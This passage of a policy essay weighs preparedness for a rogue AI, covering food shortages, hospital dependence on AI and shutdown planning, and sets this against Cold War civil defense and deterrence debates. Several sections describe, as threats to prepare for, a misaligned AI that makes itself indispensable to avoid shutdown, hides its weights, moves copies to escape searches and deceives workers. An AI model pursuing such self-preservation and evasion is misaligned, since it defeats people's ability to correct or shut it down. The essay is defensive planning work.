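Modern farms depend on fuel, fertilizer and pesticides, which take electricity and industry to make. In 2024 Jessica Moersdorf and colleagues estimated how a worldwide loss of electrical infrastructure would affect harvests of maize, rice, soybeans and wheat. Yields would fall by 15% to 37%, depending on the crop, in the first year, when farmers could still ration their remaining supplies, and by 35% to 48% once those supplies ran out. Some regions in Europe, the Americas and Asia would lose up to 75%, while most African countries would lose less.

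Trade would shrink too. In a 2025 study, Florian Jehn and colleagues found that most countries would lose between a quarter and a half of their imports of these crops after a comparable loss of infrastructure. That estimate includes only the effect of smaller harvests, so countries would import even less if ports and payment systems also stopped working.

These losses would not have to cause mass starvation. Emily Cassidy and colleagues estimated in 2013 that people eat only 55% of the world's crop calories directly. Animals eat 36%, and the other 9% goes to fuel and industrial products. A 40% fall in all crops would leave 60% of today's calories, slightly more than people now eat directly, and a 48% fall would leave 52%, slightly less. Distribution could easily be a bigger problem than the harvest, because governments would have to divert grain from livestock and fuel within months, then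 move it to hungry people with little diesel and unreliable communications.

According to Gruetzemacher, no state has used this research to improve its resilience. Some governments do prepare for ordinary shortages. Switzerland requires companies to hold several months' supply of staple foods, and in March 2025 the European Commission urged households to keep at least 72 hours of supplies.

Three days of supplies would help in a short network shutdown. But removing a spreading AI could easily take longer. In the growth model, responders needed 25 days to reduce 45 copies to one. A national stockpile like Switzerland's could last that long, if trucks could still deliver the food.

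### Services nobody will switch off

The more an essential service depends on an AI system, the more harm a shutdown does. Suppose a hospital uses AI to schedule 400 patients a day, but its staff can manage only 250 without it. Each day of a shutdown adds 150 patients to the waiting list, or 1,500 after ten days. If the hospital can then treat 30 extra patients a day, it needs another 50 days to catch up.

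Suppose every hospital in the country uses the same AI system. An official who suspects that it is misaligned has to weigh an uncertain danger against a certain loss of care. Banks and electricity companies that use the system will also ask for more time before it is switched off. After a few years, the official may have the legal power to switch it off but never be able to justify doing so.

A misaligned AI whose goal was to stay in service would also have reason to be helpful, since every hospital that came to rely on it would make a shutdown more disruptive. This is one way Gruetzemacher's "slow capture" could come about.

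Recovering from a software failure can take much longer than fixing its cause. On July 19, 2024, the security company CrowdStrike sent out a faulty update that crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers, disrupting airlines, hospitals and banks. CrowdStrike withdrew the update after 78 minutes, but technicians had to repair many of the computers by hand, and some companies needed days to recover. Jackson cites the incident as an example of how one firm's mistake can spread through its customers. These organizations were able to restore their old systems, whereas those that rely on an AI might have to do without it permanently after a shutdown.

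Organizations can avoid the worst of this by keeping a way to work without AI. In the example, training more staff so that the hospital could handle 350 patients a day without AI would cut the ten-day backlog from 1,500 to 500. But the hospital would have to pay for skills it rarely used, and a competitor that didn't could charge less. Regulators could remove that advantage by requiring every hospital to show once a year that it can work without AI for several days.

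### Planning for a sudden shutdown

Businesses may have to prepare for AI shutdowns even if no AI goes rogue, because lawmakers want the power to order them. McEachran (2026) warns in *Preparing for an AI ‘kill switch’* that a shutdown order could disrupt work around the world and that organizations need a plan for it. In addition to the AI Kill Switch Act, members of Congress introduced two related bills in September 2026, the AI Emergency Button Act and the Stop Rogue AI Act. The latter would have the National Institute of Standards and Technology develop standards for controlling AI agents.

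Jackson recommends that companies include AI failures in their continuity plans, as they already do with power cuts and extreme weather. They should limit what each agent can reach and how quickly it can act. For example, if an agent that should order one part starts ordering thousands, a limit of ten orders an hour and a check every two hours would mean it could place at most 20 orders before someone noticed. Companies may also want a way to disconnect from other firms' systems during a major incident.

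Jackson advises infrastructure operators to keep alternative communications and the ability to run equipment manually or with older systems. Data centers should be able to stop one customer's AI without shutting down everyone else's. Local emergency services need communications that work without AI. They should find out which nearby organizations use AI in ways that could endanger the public, and check whether they have the legal power to disconnect a building because of the software running in it.

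People can prepare in similar ways. Someone who lets an AI agent manage their money could keep some of it in an account that the agent can't reach. If the agent emptied or locked the main account, they could still buy food and pay the rent.

Essential services need at least one backup that uses no AI. Switching to another company's AI may be enough if only one model fails, but both models could run in the same data center, or have the same fault because they share a base model. The second company also might not have enough computers to serve thousands of organizations if they all switched at once.

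Many companies are still far from this level of preparation. In a 2026 Deloitte survey cited by Jackson, only one in five companies using AI said they had a mature system for governing autonomous agents.

### What AI companies are planning for

AI companies have also been planning for a catastrophe, but largely for its political consequences. In October, *AI companies plot "day after" scenarios for public revolt* (Curi, 2026) reported that executives at Anthropic, OpenAI and other companies were privately working through what might happen after a major AI disaster. They thought the most likely cause was a cyberattack that cut off financial services, the internet, or even power and water. Many industry insiders expected a major event within six to 12 months.

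The companies expected that the public would turn against AI and that Democrats in Congress would move quickly to shut it down. According to Curi, they worked through worst-case scenarios in their planning but focused mainly on educating members of Congress. Executives didn't expect regulation to pass at the time, but they wanted to influence the laws politicians would turn to after a disaster.

OpenAI told Curi that its teams hold preparedness exercises on a range of scenarios, which it does not treat as inevitable. Anthropic declined to comment. The companies may have other emergency plans that they haven't made public. Lawmakers will need technical advice in a crisis, though briefings won't keep essential services such as water systems running. It would be unwise for lawmakers to rely on the companies alone for that advice, because the companies have an interest in how Congress responds.

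### What resilience cannot do

Resilience measures such as stockpiles and backup systems give responders more time to find a rogue AI, but they don't remove it. An AI that has hidden its weights can wait until food runs low and the public demands its networks back. Measures that only some countries adopt also leave gaps. If robots in one country need permission to run, an AI can look for robots in another.

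Ordinary disaster planning also assumes that nothing will study the plan and try to defeat it. Suppose a hospital's grid supply fails on 1% of days and its generator fails to start 5% of the time. If these failures are independent, the hospital will have no power on one day in 2,000. But an AI could attack the grid and the generator's controls on the same day, so the failures would no longer be independent. A simpler generator with no network connection would be harder to attack, but it would still need fuel, and the AI might disrupt the deliveries.

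Backups also won't help much if an AI can persuade people not to use them. The Robot Insurgency participants worried about public panic, but complacency could be as harmful. If the system still seems to work well, voters may see no reason to accept a shutdown, even if there is plenty of food in storage.

Some measures could also help the AI. Spare transformers and local generators keep hospitals open when the grid fails, but similar equipment kept Virginia's data centers running when they lost grid power in July 2026. Planners who make electricity more reliable therefore need to decide which buildings should keep power in an emergency, and give someone a way to cut backup power at the others.

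## Cold War civil defense and the objection that it was futile

During the Cold War, the United States, the Soviet Union and Switzerland tried to protect their people from nuclear attack with shelters, evacuation plans and stockpiles, measures known as civil defense. Critics called these programs futile, and a similar belief now discourages planning for a rogue AI.

### What the United States built

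The Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb in August 1949, and the Korean War began the following June. Congress responded with the Federal Civil Defense Act of 1950. According to the Virginia Department of Emergency Management's *Civil Defense*, the act covered preparation for an attack, such as warning systems and shelters, as well as firefighting, rescue and urgent repairs afterward.

The new Federal Civil Defense Administration asked for $403 million in its first year, including $250 million to find, improve and build shelters in likely target cities. Congress gave it $31.75 million, about 8% of the request. *American Civil Defense 1945* (Blanchard, 1985), a history published by the Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA), partly blames the agency's own witnesses, who couldn't tell Congress what the $250 million would buy or how many lives it would save. The agency's director had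 also guessed that a complete system would cost $300 billion, and the figure hurt the program for years even though nobody was proposing to build such a system.

Hydrogen bombs soon made the early plans obsolete. After the Soviet Union tested one in 1953, American officials gave up on sheltering people in the cities and planned to evacuate them before the bombers arrived. Then a US test in the Pacific in March 1954 showed that fallout, the radioactive dust from an explosion near the ground, could make thousands of square miles deadly. Evacuees would need shelter wherever they went. Under one plan, they would have dug trenches beside the highways and covered them with tarpaper.

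In 1957 the Gaither committee, a panel advising President Eisenhower, recommended spending $25 billion over several years on fallout shelters for the whole country, and expected this to prevent nearly half the casualties of a nuclear war. That was about $145 per American, or a little more than half of that year's military spending. Eisenhower, who wanted a balanced budget and better relations with Moscow, rejected the proposal.

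In May 1961 President Kennedy told Congress that civil defense could not deter an attack but was worth having as insurance against an accident, a miscalculation or an irrational enemy. That July, during the Berlin crisis, he urged Americans to build shelters at home (Wende Museum, 2026). Congress approved all of the $207.6 million he requested, and federal surveyors began looking for basements and other spaces that could serve as public fallout shelters. By November 1963 they had found room for 110 million people, but only 14 million of these places, enough for about 7% of the population, had food and water.

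Congress lost interest when the Berlin crisis eased. Kennedy asked for $695 million the next year, and Congress gave him roughly half of what it had approved the year before. After the Cuban missile crisis, the House passed a bill to subsidize new shelters, but a Senate subcommittee shelved it in 1964 because President Johnson gave no sign of wanting it. The annual request fell from $358 million to $77 million during Johnson's presidency.

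In 1975 planners returned to evacuation under a new name, crisis relocation. If war seemed likely, people would leave the cities for the countryside over several days. President Reagan proposed a seven-year program costing $4.2 billion, but Congress approved only $148 million of the $252 million he wanted for the first year. The House Appropriations Committee said it did not believe relocation would work. GAO, Congress's audit agency, found that FEMA had concentrated on areas near military bases instead of the cities at highest risk, and that several critical parts of the plan had no funding. Some cities, including Cambridge, Massachusetts, refused to take part. FEMA then began merging its nuclear evacuation plans with those for hurricanes and chemical accidents, and crisis relocation faded during the 1980s.

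### The Soviet and Swiss programs

The Soviet program was much larger. The Office of Technology Assessment's *The Effects of Nuclear War* (1979), a study for the US Senate, reports that it had more than 100,000 full-time staff and that all citizens had to take some training. Each city resident was assigned to a particular collective farm in an evacuation. But an American intelligence estimate held that the blast shelters could hold only 10% to 20% of the urban population. Soviet planners also kept building enormous factories that made easy targets. One truck and car complex, about the size of Manhattan, made a fifth of the country's motor vehicles.

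*Armageddon Insurance* (Geist, 2019) compares the American and Soviet civil defense programs using archives in the United States, Russia and Ukraine. Officials in both countries came to see their own programs as failures, and Soviet leaders' doubts grew after the Chernobyl nuclear accident in 1986.

In a talk on the research behind the book, Geist (2014) argued that domestic politics shaped civil defense in both countries, sometimes in contradiction to their military plans. He rejected the common explanation that the American program was small because leaders knew nuclear war would be suicidal. Blanchard also blames politics, including weak leadership and presidents with other priorities, and adds that every government study published between 1945 and 1974 found that civil defense could save tens of millions of lives. FEMA employed Blanchard and had an interest in that finding. Still, if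 Congress underfunded the program for political reasons, its poor condition is little evidence of whether a well-funded one would have worked.

Switzerland did build shelters for everyone, though it took decades. A 1963 law required the owners of new buildings to include a shelter or pay toward a public one, and the country now has about nine million places for about nine million residents. This shows that a rich country can afford to shelter its whole population, but nobody has attacked Switzerland, so the number of people the shelters would save is unknown.

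### The case that it was futile

The objection rests on four premises:

1. A nuclear attack would overwhelm any protection that a country could afford.
2. An attacker can add weapons more cheaply than a defender can add shelter.
3. The survivors could not rebuild.
4. People would not follow the plans.

A program could fail if the first, third or fourth premise alone is true. If the second is true, even shelters that work today will stop working once the enemy builds more missiles.

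Many of the critics' arguments appear in *The Counterfeit Ark* (1984), a collection on crisis relocation that Jennifer Leaning and Langley Keyes edited for Physicians for Social Responsibility. In the foreword, Jerome Wiesner, a former presidential science adviser, calls relocation wrong morally, strategically and operationally. In a hostile review, *Book ignores Soviet peril in attack on civil defense*, Sincere (1984) accepts that some of the book's criticisms are valid but treats them as reasons to improve the plans.

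### How many people would die?

The Office of Technology Assessment examined four attacks of very different sizes. Its estimates cover only the first 30 days or so, before most deaths from hunger, cold and untreated injuries would occur.

| Target | Deaths | Main causes |
|---|---|---|
| One city, Detroit or Leningrad | 220,000 to 2.5 million | Blast and fire |
| Oil refineries, using ten missiles | About 5 million Americans or 1 million Soviet citizens | Blast, fire and fallout |
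| Missile silos and bases for bombers and submarines | From under 1% to 11% of Americans, or from under 1% to 5% of Soviet citizens | Fallout |
| Military and economic targets, using much of the arsenal | 35% to 77% of Americans (70 to 160 million), or 20% to 40% of Soviet citizens | Blast and fallout |

The ranges are wide because the results depend on the weather, the kinds of weapons and how many people find shelter. The study concluded that sheltering and evacuation could save lives but that a program to provide them would not necessarily be effective. Survivors would also need food, water, medicine and somebody to organize them.

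### Protection from blast

The first two premises are most convincing for people close to an explosion. Engineers measure blast as pressure above normal, in pounds per square inch (psi). A blast of 5 to 10 psi will destroy most city buildings, and the study counts a shelter as a blast shelter if it withstands about 10 psi.

A one-megaton explosion on the ground in Detroit would produce a blast pressure of at least 5 psi out to 2.7 miles and at least 12 psi out to 1.7 miles. Shelters that withstood 12 psi would therefore reduce the area in which people were in great danger to (1.7/2.7)², or about 40%, of its original size. Three warheads of the same size, aimed at different parts of the city, would more than cancel that reduction. A single Soviet SS-18 missile could carry ten smaller warheads, while the city would have to build thousands of shelters.

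To destroy shelters that withstand 40 or 50 psi, which the study considers attainable, an attacker has to explode warheads closer to the ground, where they destroy ordinary buildings over a smaller area. But no practical shelter survives a direct hit, and people might have less than half an hour to reach one. A large fire could also use up the air inside or leave the rubble above too hot to cross for days.

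### Protection from fallout

Fallout kills people far from any target, but a thick layer of ordinary material stops most of the radiation. About 12 inches of concrete or 18 inches of earth cuts it to a tenth. If *D* is the total dose outdoors and *x* is the thickness of the earth in inches, the dose inside a basement that already blocks nine-tenths of the radiation is roughly

*D* × 0.1 × 10^(−*x*/18)

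Suppose the dose outdoors totals 4,000 units in the first week. A family in the bare basement would receive about 400, which could kill around half of those exposed without treatment. With 18 inches of earth against the windows and exposed walls, they would receive 40, and with 36 inches, 4.

The second premise fails here. An attacker would have to produce ten times as much fallout to deliver the original dose through 18 inches of earth, and a hundred times as much to deliver it through 36 inches, while the family would only have to add more earth. In tests by Oak Ridge National Laboratory, families with tools and instructions built adequate shelters in 24 to 36 hours.

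Fallout also weakens with time. By a common rule of thumb, its intensity drops to a tenth each time the hours since the explosion multiply by seven, so after two days it is about a hundredth of what it was after one hour. People might still have to stay inside for a few days to more than a month. They would need water, food and ventilation, and the American government had let its shelter supplies expire. Frozen ground would make the digging much harder, and many homes in the South and West have no basement.

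### Protection in a limited attack

The objection is weakest for an attack on missile silos and military bases, because most deaths would come from fallout and the attacker would gain nothing militarily by killing people in shelters. The study estimated that up to 20 million Americans could die if the weather was bad and nobody built new shelters. Good sheltering could save many of them, but more than a million would die even in the study's best case.

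But nobody could be sure that a war would stay limited. Officials had also understated how deadly a limited war would be. According to Physics Today's *An assessment of the effects of nuclear war*, the Pentagon gave the Senate surprisingly low casualty estimates in the mid-1970s, and the Office of Technology Assessment found some of the assumptions behind them unreasonable.

### An attacker who changes targets

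A defense that works against one plan of attack may fail if the enemy knows about it. In *The Counterfeit Ark*, the retired admiral Noel Gayler argued that if Americans evacuated their cities, the Soviet Union would target the places they had gone to. Sincere called this ludicrous because it contradicted Soviet military doctrine.

Government analysts had already estimated how much such a change would matter. An appendix, republished in Atomic Archive's *The Effects of Nuclear War*, gives the share of the Soviet population that an American attack would kill:

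| Targets | People stay where they are | People evacuate |
|---|---|---|
| Military and economic | 20% to 40% | 9% to 14% |
| Military, economic and the population itself | 40% to 50% | 22% to 46% |

Retargeting would cancel much of the benefit of evacuation, but probably not all of it. The same appendix estimates that a Soviet attack aimed partly at people would kill 60% to 88% of Americans if they stayed where they were and 28% to 51% if they evacuated. These figures come from several studies with different assumptions, so the comparisons are rough.

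Estimates of how well evacuation would protect the Soviet population differed partly because they were based on different assumptions about what the Americans would do. Boeing estimated that only 2% of the population would die if the evacuation went to plan and people built hasty shelters. The US Arms Control and Disarmament Agency replied that even after a completely successful evacuation, the United States could kill 70 to 85 million people if it set out to do so. Both could be right, because Boeing assumed that the United States would keep to its original targets.

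### Would people follow the plans?

Evacuation was the most demanding measure for the people involved. Officials would have to move millions of residents in a few days and then feed and shelter them. The Office of Technology Assessment thought this was feasible in much of the Midwest and South but perhaps impossible in the crowded corridor between Boston and Washington. If the attack came while the roads were full, more people might die than if everyone had stayed home.

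Exercises offered little evidence, because no American government had ever attempted a large evacuation for nuclear war. In one exercise in December 1958, California officials moved about 500 families from Solano County to Chico for one night.

During the accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979, Pennsylvania's governor advised pregnant women and young children living within five miles to leave. That advice covered roughly 3,500 people, but about 144,000 left. In *The Counterfeit Ark*, the planner Philip Herr used the episode to question crisis relocation. Sincere drew the opposite conclusion, that people will flee anyway and a plan would make their flight less chaotic. The episode partly supports both views. People were willing to leave, but most of those who left hadn't been advised to, and a plan with 3,500 beds would have housed only a small fraction of them.

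The fourth premise therefore counts strongly against a detailed timetable for evacuating New York, but less against advice to stay in the basement and pile earth against the windows, because a family can follow that advice without anyone else's cooperation.

### Kahn's recovery table

Herman Kahn, a physicist and military strategist at RAND, gave the best-known reply to the objection. Kahn (1959), in *How Many Can Be Saved*, argued that a nuclear war would be a catastrophe, in some ways an unprecedented one, but still a limited one. In his book *On Thermonuclear War* (1960) he tried to show how much the limits mattered, with a table of "tragic but distinguishable" outcomes for the United States:

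| Americans dead | Years for the economy to recover |
|---|---|
| 2 million | 1 |
| 5 million | 2 |
| 10 million | 5 |
| 20 million | 10 |
| 40 million | 20 |
| 80 million | 50 |
| 160 million | 100 |

Kahn wanted readers to stop treating all of these wars as equivalent. If shelters moved the outcome from the sixth row to the fifth, they would save 40 million lives and spare survivors 30 years of hardship. They would not be futile just because 40 million other people had died.

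His case for recovery divided the United States into an "A country" of the 50 to 100 largest cities and a "B country" of everything else. He argued that the small towns and farms of the B country could survive without the big cities and eventually rebuild them. The last row of the table, with 160 million dead and recovery in a century, is less absurd than it looks. The United States had about 180 million people in 1960, so 20 million would be left. If production fell in proportion, it would have to grow ninefold to recover, which would take a century at 2.2% a year. In a chapter that Atomic Archive has republished, the Office of Technology Assessment allowed that even a few million people could sustain a reasonably modern economy under favorable circumstances.

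Those circumstances are the table's main weakness. Kahn listed several optimistic assumptions behind his recovery estimates, including that survivors would patch up the economy quickly, deal with specific shortages, keep their habits of work and thrift, and face a favorable political situation. If he was wrong about any of these, a country could recover much more slowly than the table shows for the same number of deaths.

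A country might not recover at all. The Office of Technology Assessment describes survivors as racing to produce as much as they consume before their stocks run out. Suppose they produce 40% of what they need in the first month and have 12 months' worth of supplies in storage. If they raise production by five percentage points a month, they will use about four months' worth of supplies before they can support themselves. If they raise it by only one point a month, the stocks will run out after 25 months, when they are still producing less than two-thirds of what they need. The same number of people could have died in both cases. Kahn's table gives a longer recovery for each larger disaster, but a country that runs out of stocks before it can support itself keeps getting poorer.

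Kahn also assumed that the effects he left out were unimportant. In 1983 Richard Turco, Carl Sagan and three colleagues calculated that smoke from burning cities could block sunlight and cool continents. In 2022 Lili Xia and colleagues estimated that more than five billion people could starve after a full-scale war between the United States and Russia. These are uncertain estimates of an extreme case, but they make the recovery times in the last rows of the table hard to believe.

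The table's top rows are the most useful. Societies have lost a few percent of their people in earlier wars and epidemics and rebuilt afterward, so the third premise is probably false for a small attack, but nobody knows whether it is true for the largest attacks.

### What carries over to AI

A rogue AI differs from a nuclear enemy in ways that strengthen some of these premises and weaken others.

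Adding another warhead costs millions of dollars, but running another copy of an AI costs only the computing power, which the AI might steal. One day of OpenAI's investigation into the July 2026 incident cost as much as about 3,000 of GPT-6.2 Astra's break-ins at the UK AI Security Institute's unguarded test network. Break-ins at guarded networks would probably cost more, but a defender who has to find and repair every damaged machine still has to spend more than the attacker, as a city building blast shelters did, and the gap is probably wider.

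Some defenses against AI are more like the pile of earth. Each bit added to an encryption key doubles the number of keys an attacker would have to try, so ten more bits multiply the attacker's work by 1,024 while adding almost none for the defender. This advantage would disappear if an AI found a mathematical shortcut, and AI systems have already produced new results in cryptography. Physical controls don't have that weakness. If a water valve has no motor and no network connection, an AI can't turn it directly, however many copies are running, although any copy could try to trick a worker into turning it.

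Soviet planners could aim at evacuees only by changing their targets before launch, but an AI could respond to each containment measure as it happened, for example by moving its copies when it noticed a search. The evacuation estimates suggest judging a defense against such an opponent by how much of its benefit would remain if the opponent had read the plan. A secret list of data centers to disconnect would lose most of its value if the AI found it, while a warehouse full of grain would lose much less.

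Responders to a rogue AI can also weaken the attacker, which civil defense could not do. Each copy of the AI they switch off makes its next attack weaker, at least while it still depends on human infrastructure. Shelters and evacuation did not reduce the number of Soviet warheads, and Soviet missiles did not need American electricity to reach their targets.

Kahn's central point, that disasters differ in size, applies well to AI. Hugging Face recovered from the July 2026 attack. The objection that preparation is futile is correct for a superintelligence that can overpower everyone, but many failures would fall between these extremes.

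Suppose preparation saves an average of $50 billion in each failure that people can recover from, and nothing in a failure that is final. Preparation is then worth an average of $45 billion per failure if one failure in ten is final, and $5 billion if nine in ten are. A high chance of a final failure therefore reduces how much a government should spend on preparation, and may be a reason to spend the money on prevention instead, but it doesn't make preparation useless.

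The mix of failures could also change quickly. American officials settled on evacuation after the Soviet hydrogen bomb, and the Pacific test undermined that plan within about a year. AI is changing at least as fast, and models beat the AI Security Institute's hardest test much sooner than the test's builders expected. Defenses that depend on an AI's current level of skill will need frequent replacement, but a hospital prepared to work from paper charts can do so whichever model has failed.

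An AI that took down networks and electricity would leave most houses, fields and workers unharmed, so recovery should be much easier than after a nuclear war of any size. Survivors would still have to restore production before their supplies ran out. The greater danger is that the attack may not be over. The Office of Technology Assessment assumed for simplicity that each nuclear war it studied ended after one attack, but warned that a few more weapons could later destroy whatever the survivors had begun to rebuild. Similarly, a stored copy of the AI could wait until the networks came back and then attack what had been rebuilt.

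Containing an AI would require less of the public than evacuating a city. Most people would have to put up with a blackout or a lost internet connection, while engineers at data centers and power companies did the difficult work. But Three Mile Island suggests that many more people will respond to official instructions than officials intend. If a government told the customers of one bank to use cash for a week, customers of every bank might try to withdraw their savings. Unlike a bomb, an AI could also contradict the authorities by flooding the country with false instructions.

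American civil defense had another problem that preparation for AI could easily repeat. In the 1970s officials stopped stocking shelters and planned to do it during a crisis instead. Blanchard quotes a 1966 letter to President Johnson in which a group including Kahn and several former officials warned that reliance on last-minute preparations was "a dangerous illusion". Crisis relocation had the same weakness, since it needed several days' warning. The Virginia Department of Emergency Management now wants to revive civil defense for large cyberattacks, the existing threat most similar to a rogue AI, and recommends buying supplies as they are needed instead of stockpiling them. That could work after an ordinary storm, but a city can't order generators during an attack that has shut down its suppliers, its bank and its phones.

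## The objection that defenses are destabilizing

Some critics of civil defense feared that it might work. A country whose people could survive retaliation would have less reason to avoid nuclear war, and its rival would know this. The argument has four premises:

1. Peace between nuclear powers depends on each being able to destroy the other even after the other has struck first.
2. Protecting a population weakens the rival's ability to retaliate.
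3. The rival responds by building more weapons, or by preparing to use the ones it has sooner.
4. Evacuating cities in a crisis looks like preparation for an attack, because a country about to strike would want its people out of reach of retaliation.

Robert McNamara, the US defense secretary from 1961 to 1968, did the most to turn this reasoning into policy. McNamara (1967), in *"Mutual Deterrence" Speech by Sec. of Defense Robert McNamara*, defined "assured destruction" as the ability to do unacceptable damage to any attacker even after a surprise first strike. He said that American forces on alert carried more than 2,200 nuclear weapons, and that 400 of them could destroy over a third of the Soviet population and half of Soviet industry. Soviet defenses would have had to stop more than 80% of those 2,200 weapons to keep the damage below that level.

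Thomas Schelling's *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960) explains why timing matters with the example of an armed homeowner who comes downstairs at night and meets an armed burglar. Both might prefer that the burglar leave, but each may shoot because he fears that the other is about to. Schelling, an economist, concluded that protecting weapons did more to prevent a surprise attack than protecting people, because a country whose missiles will survive an attack does not need to strike first.

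### From McNamara's memo to the 1972 treaty

McNamara applied the argument to missile defense in his *Draft Memorandum From Secretary of Defense McNamara to President Johnson*, written in late 1966. The military chiefs wanted a system that would protect 25 American cities. McNamara replied that the Soviet Union would be "forced to react" by adding weapons, so the system would not make an attack less likely or meaningfully reduce the damage from one.

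In June 1967, McNamara made the same case to the Soviet premier, Alexei Kosygin, over lunch at a summit in New Jersey. The National Security Archive's *strategic stability during middle cold war* (2021) describes Kosygin as bemused. In his speech that September, McNamara called the problem the "action-reaction phenomenon" (U.S. Department of Defense, *McNamara Announces ABM Deployment*, 1967).

He did not object to every defense. In his memo to Johnson, he allowed that a limited system costing about $4 billion might be worth having against an accidental launch or against China, which then had very few missiles. He estimated that it could keep American deaths below two million if China attacked with 75 missiles. A system that small would have left the Soviet Union able to retaliate.

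The Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty of 1972 limited the United States and the Soviet Union to two missile defense sites each, with up to 100 launchers per site. In 1974 they cut this to one site each. They reasoned that if neither side could defend its whole territory, neither would need more missiles to get through the other's defenses. The treaty did not restrict shelters or evacuation plans.

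### When striking first pays

A simple illustration with invented numbers shows how protection can affect a decision to attack. Let *F* be a country's loss if it strikes first and suffers retaliation, *S* its loss if the rival strikes first, and *p* the chance that the rival will attack if the country waits. Waiting costs *p* × *S* on average, so striking first pays when

*p* > *F*/*S*

| Protection | *F* | *S* | Striking first pays if *p* is above |
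|---|---|---|---|
| None | 90 | 100 | 0.9 |
| Evacuation that helps only the attacker | 30 | 100 | 0.3 |
| Protection that also works when struck | 30 | 40 | 0.75 |

In the second row, the country evacuates its cities before attacking. If it waits, people eventually have to go home, and a later attack would hit them there. Suppose its leaders think there is a 40% chance that the rival will attack. Without an evacuation, the expected loss is 40 from waiting and 90 from striking first, so they wait. Once the cities are empty, the expected loss from striking first drops to 30, which is less than the loss from waiting, and they have to decide before people start to return. The rival can do the same calculation, which gives it a reason to attack before the evacuation is complete.

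Permanent shelters are much safer by this measure. With them, waiting leads to an average loss of 16 instead of 40, while striking first still leads to a loss of 30. However, they lower the threshold from 0.9 to 0.75, because in this example they reduce the attacker's losses by a larger proportion than the victim's. Protection leaves the threshold unchanged only if it reduces *F* and *S* by the same proportion.

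The model leaves out many factors, including any gain from victory and most leaders' horror of starting a nuclear war. But it explains why a plan to evacuate during a crisis could be more dangerous than shelters built years earlier, even if both would save the same number of people.

### The case against unequal protection

The conservative Heritage Foundation's *The New Case for Civil Defense* (1984) argued that the danger came from one side having far more protection than the other. The Soviet Union was spending $2 billion to $3 billion a year on civil defense, more than ten times the American budget, which came to about 80 cents per person. A 1978 CIA study estimated that if the Soviet Union had a week or more to prepare, its casualties in a nuclear war would fall to the low tens of millions. The paper argued that Soviet leaders might accept losses on that scale while American leaders,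 with no comparable protection, might be afraid to retaliate, and that an American program would restore the balance.

This is a reasonable objection to staying unprotected while a rival builds shelters. But it depends on the idea that protecting people can weaken deterrence, since that is why the Soviet program was supposed to be dangerous. The foundation called American civil defense fundamentally nonthreatening, and Soviet planners could have said the same about theirs. The foundation also portrayed the Kremlin as confident, which fits poorly with Geist's archival finding that Soviet officials came to see their own program as a failure.

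### What happened

The record supports the prediction of an arms race, at least for missile defense. By 1966 the Soviet Union was building a system around Moscow that would have 96 launchers, and another, known as Tallinn, across its northwest. Tallinn turned out to be an air defense system, but at the time American intelligence agencies disagreed about whether it was meant to stop missiles or aircraft. McNamara planned for the worse case and assumed that major Soviet cities would have missile defenses by the early 1970s. His memo's options for offsetting changes in Soviet forces included faster work on a new submarine missile and a land-based missile carrying three warheads.

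Limiting missile defenses did not end the arms race. American spending on missile defense research fell from $2.1 billion in 1971 to $100 million in 1976, but the United States and the Soviet Union both kept adding long-range warheads into the 1980s. The United States left the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty in 2002. In a chapter of *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), the political scientist James Fearon writes that this withdrawal and American missile defenses appear to have contributed to Russia's development of new weapons, including a nuclear-powered torpedo that missile defenses can't stop.

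There is much less evidence that shelters had such effects. The American program was never large enough to test the idea. Switzerland sheltered nearly everyone without alarming its neighbors, but it had no nuclear weapons, so its shelters could not make a first strike more attractive.

The fear that evacuating cities would provoke a nuclear attack was never tested, because no government ever saw a rival's cities emptying in a crisis. But the fear was real. In 1983 the KGB told its London office to look for signs that NATO was preparing a nuclear attack, including civil defense preparations and activity at blood donation centers.

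### How a useless defense can be dangerous

Critics called civil defense both futile and destabilizing. The two criticisms are compatible, because a defense can provoke a rival that merely believes it might work, as happened with the Tallinn system.

Suppose a country wants to be able to hit its rival with 400 warheads. If it believes the rival's defenses will stop 75% of incoming warheads, it needs 1,600. If the defenses actually stop only 10%, 1,440 warheads get through in a war, and the defended country suffers far more than it would have without defenses.

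A defense can also work at first and then become futile because the rival responds to it, as McNamara predicted. In either case, the remedy is to make the defense's purpose and limits visible to the other side. This was easier with launchers that satellites could count than it will be with software.

### Deterrence by sabotage

The same argument has returned in the competition to build advanced AI. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) propose a form of deterrence called Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM). They expect that if a country were on the verge of dominating the world through superintelligence, its rivals would sabotage it. They might corrupt its training runs, attack its computers or, as a last resort, bomb its data centers. If every government expects this, none should try to race ahead. The threat would also apply to a project whose developers had lost control of it, since a rogue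 AI could endanger other countries.

This kind of deterrence works only while AI projects remain easy to sabotage, just as assured destruction required cities to remain exposed. Hendrycks and colleagues take the ABM Treaty as a model for keeping AI projects vulnerable. They expect burying data centers to be slow and expensive, and they warn that even rumors of such a project could alarm rivals. A rival may decide it has to attack before a bunker is finished, when the bunker may still give the AI no protection.

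In *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, RAND researcher Michael Mazarr doubts that the threat is credible. He argues that neither the United States nor China could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's territory without nuclear weapons, and that there is no obvious point at which a rival's progress would justify an attack. He adds that MAIM gets the Cold War backward, because nuclear peace depended on neither side being able to win by striking first, while MAIM depends on both sides being ready to strike first.

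Governments would also have to know what was happening inside each other's laboratories. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* warns that they might miss an important advance or mistake ordinary work for a threat. Suppose spies watch 20 foreign projects a year and have a 5% chance of misjudging each one as dangerous. If the errors are independent, there is about a 64% chance of at least one false alarm each year. A government that responded to a false alarm with a cyberattack might cause only a diplomatic dispute, but a missile strike could start a war.

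The case for sabotage also assumes that whoever builds superintelligence first will dominate everyone else. Wildeford's *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work* lists this assumption as the first step in the argument. Fearon thinks a well-prepared nuclear power could still deter a country with far better AI. To disarm the nuclear power, an attacker would have to find and destroy submarines, mobile launchers and hidden bombs in an operation with thousands of uncertain steps that nobody could rehearse. If 1,000 independent steps all had to succeed, and each had a 99.9% chance of success, the whole attack would succeed only about 37% of the time.

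Even if Fearon is right, leaders may not believe it. In another chapter of the collection, the RAND political scientist Karl Mueller argues that leaders' expectations of advanced AI matter more for stability than its actual capabilities. For example, Smith and colleagues report that in a RAND exercise about a race to build AGI, participants' beliefs about the advantage of building it first affected how seriously they considered measures that could help American AI development but make a crisis more dangerous.

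### What hardened data centers would change

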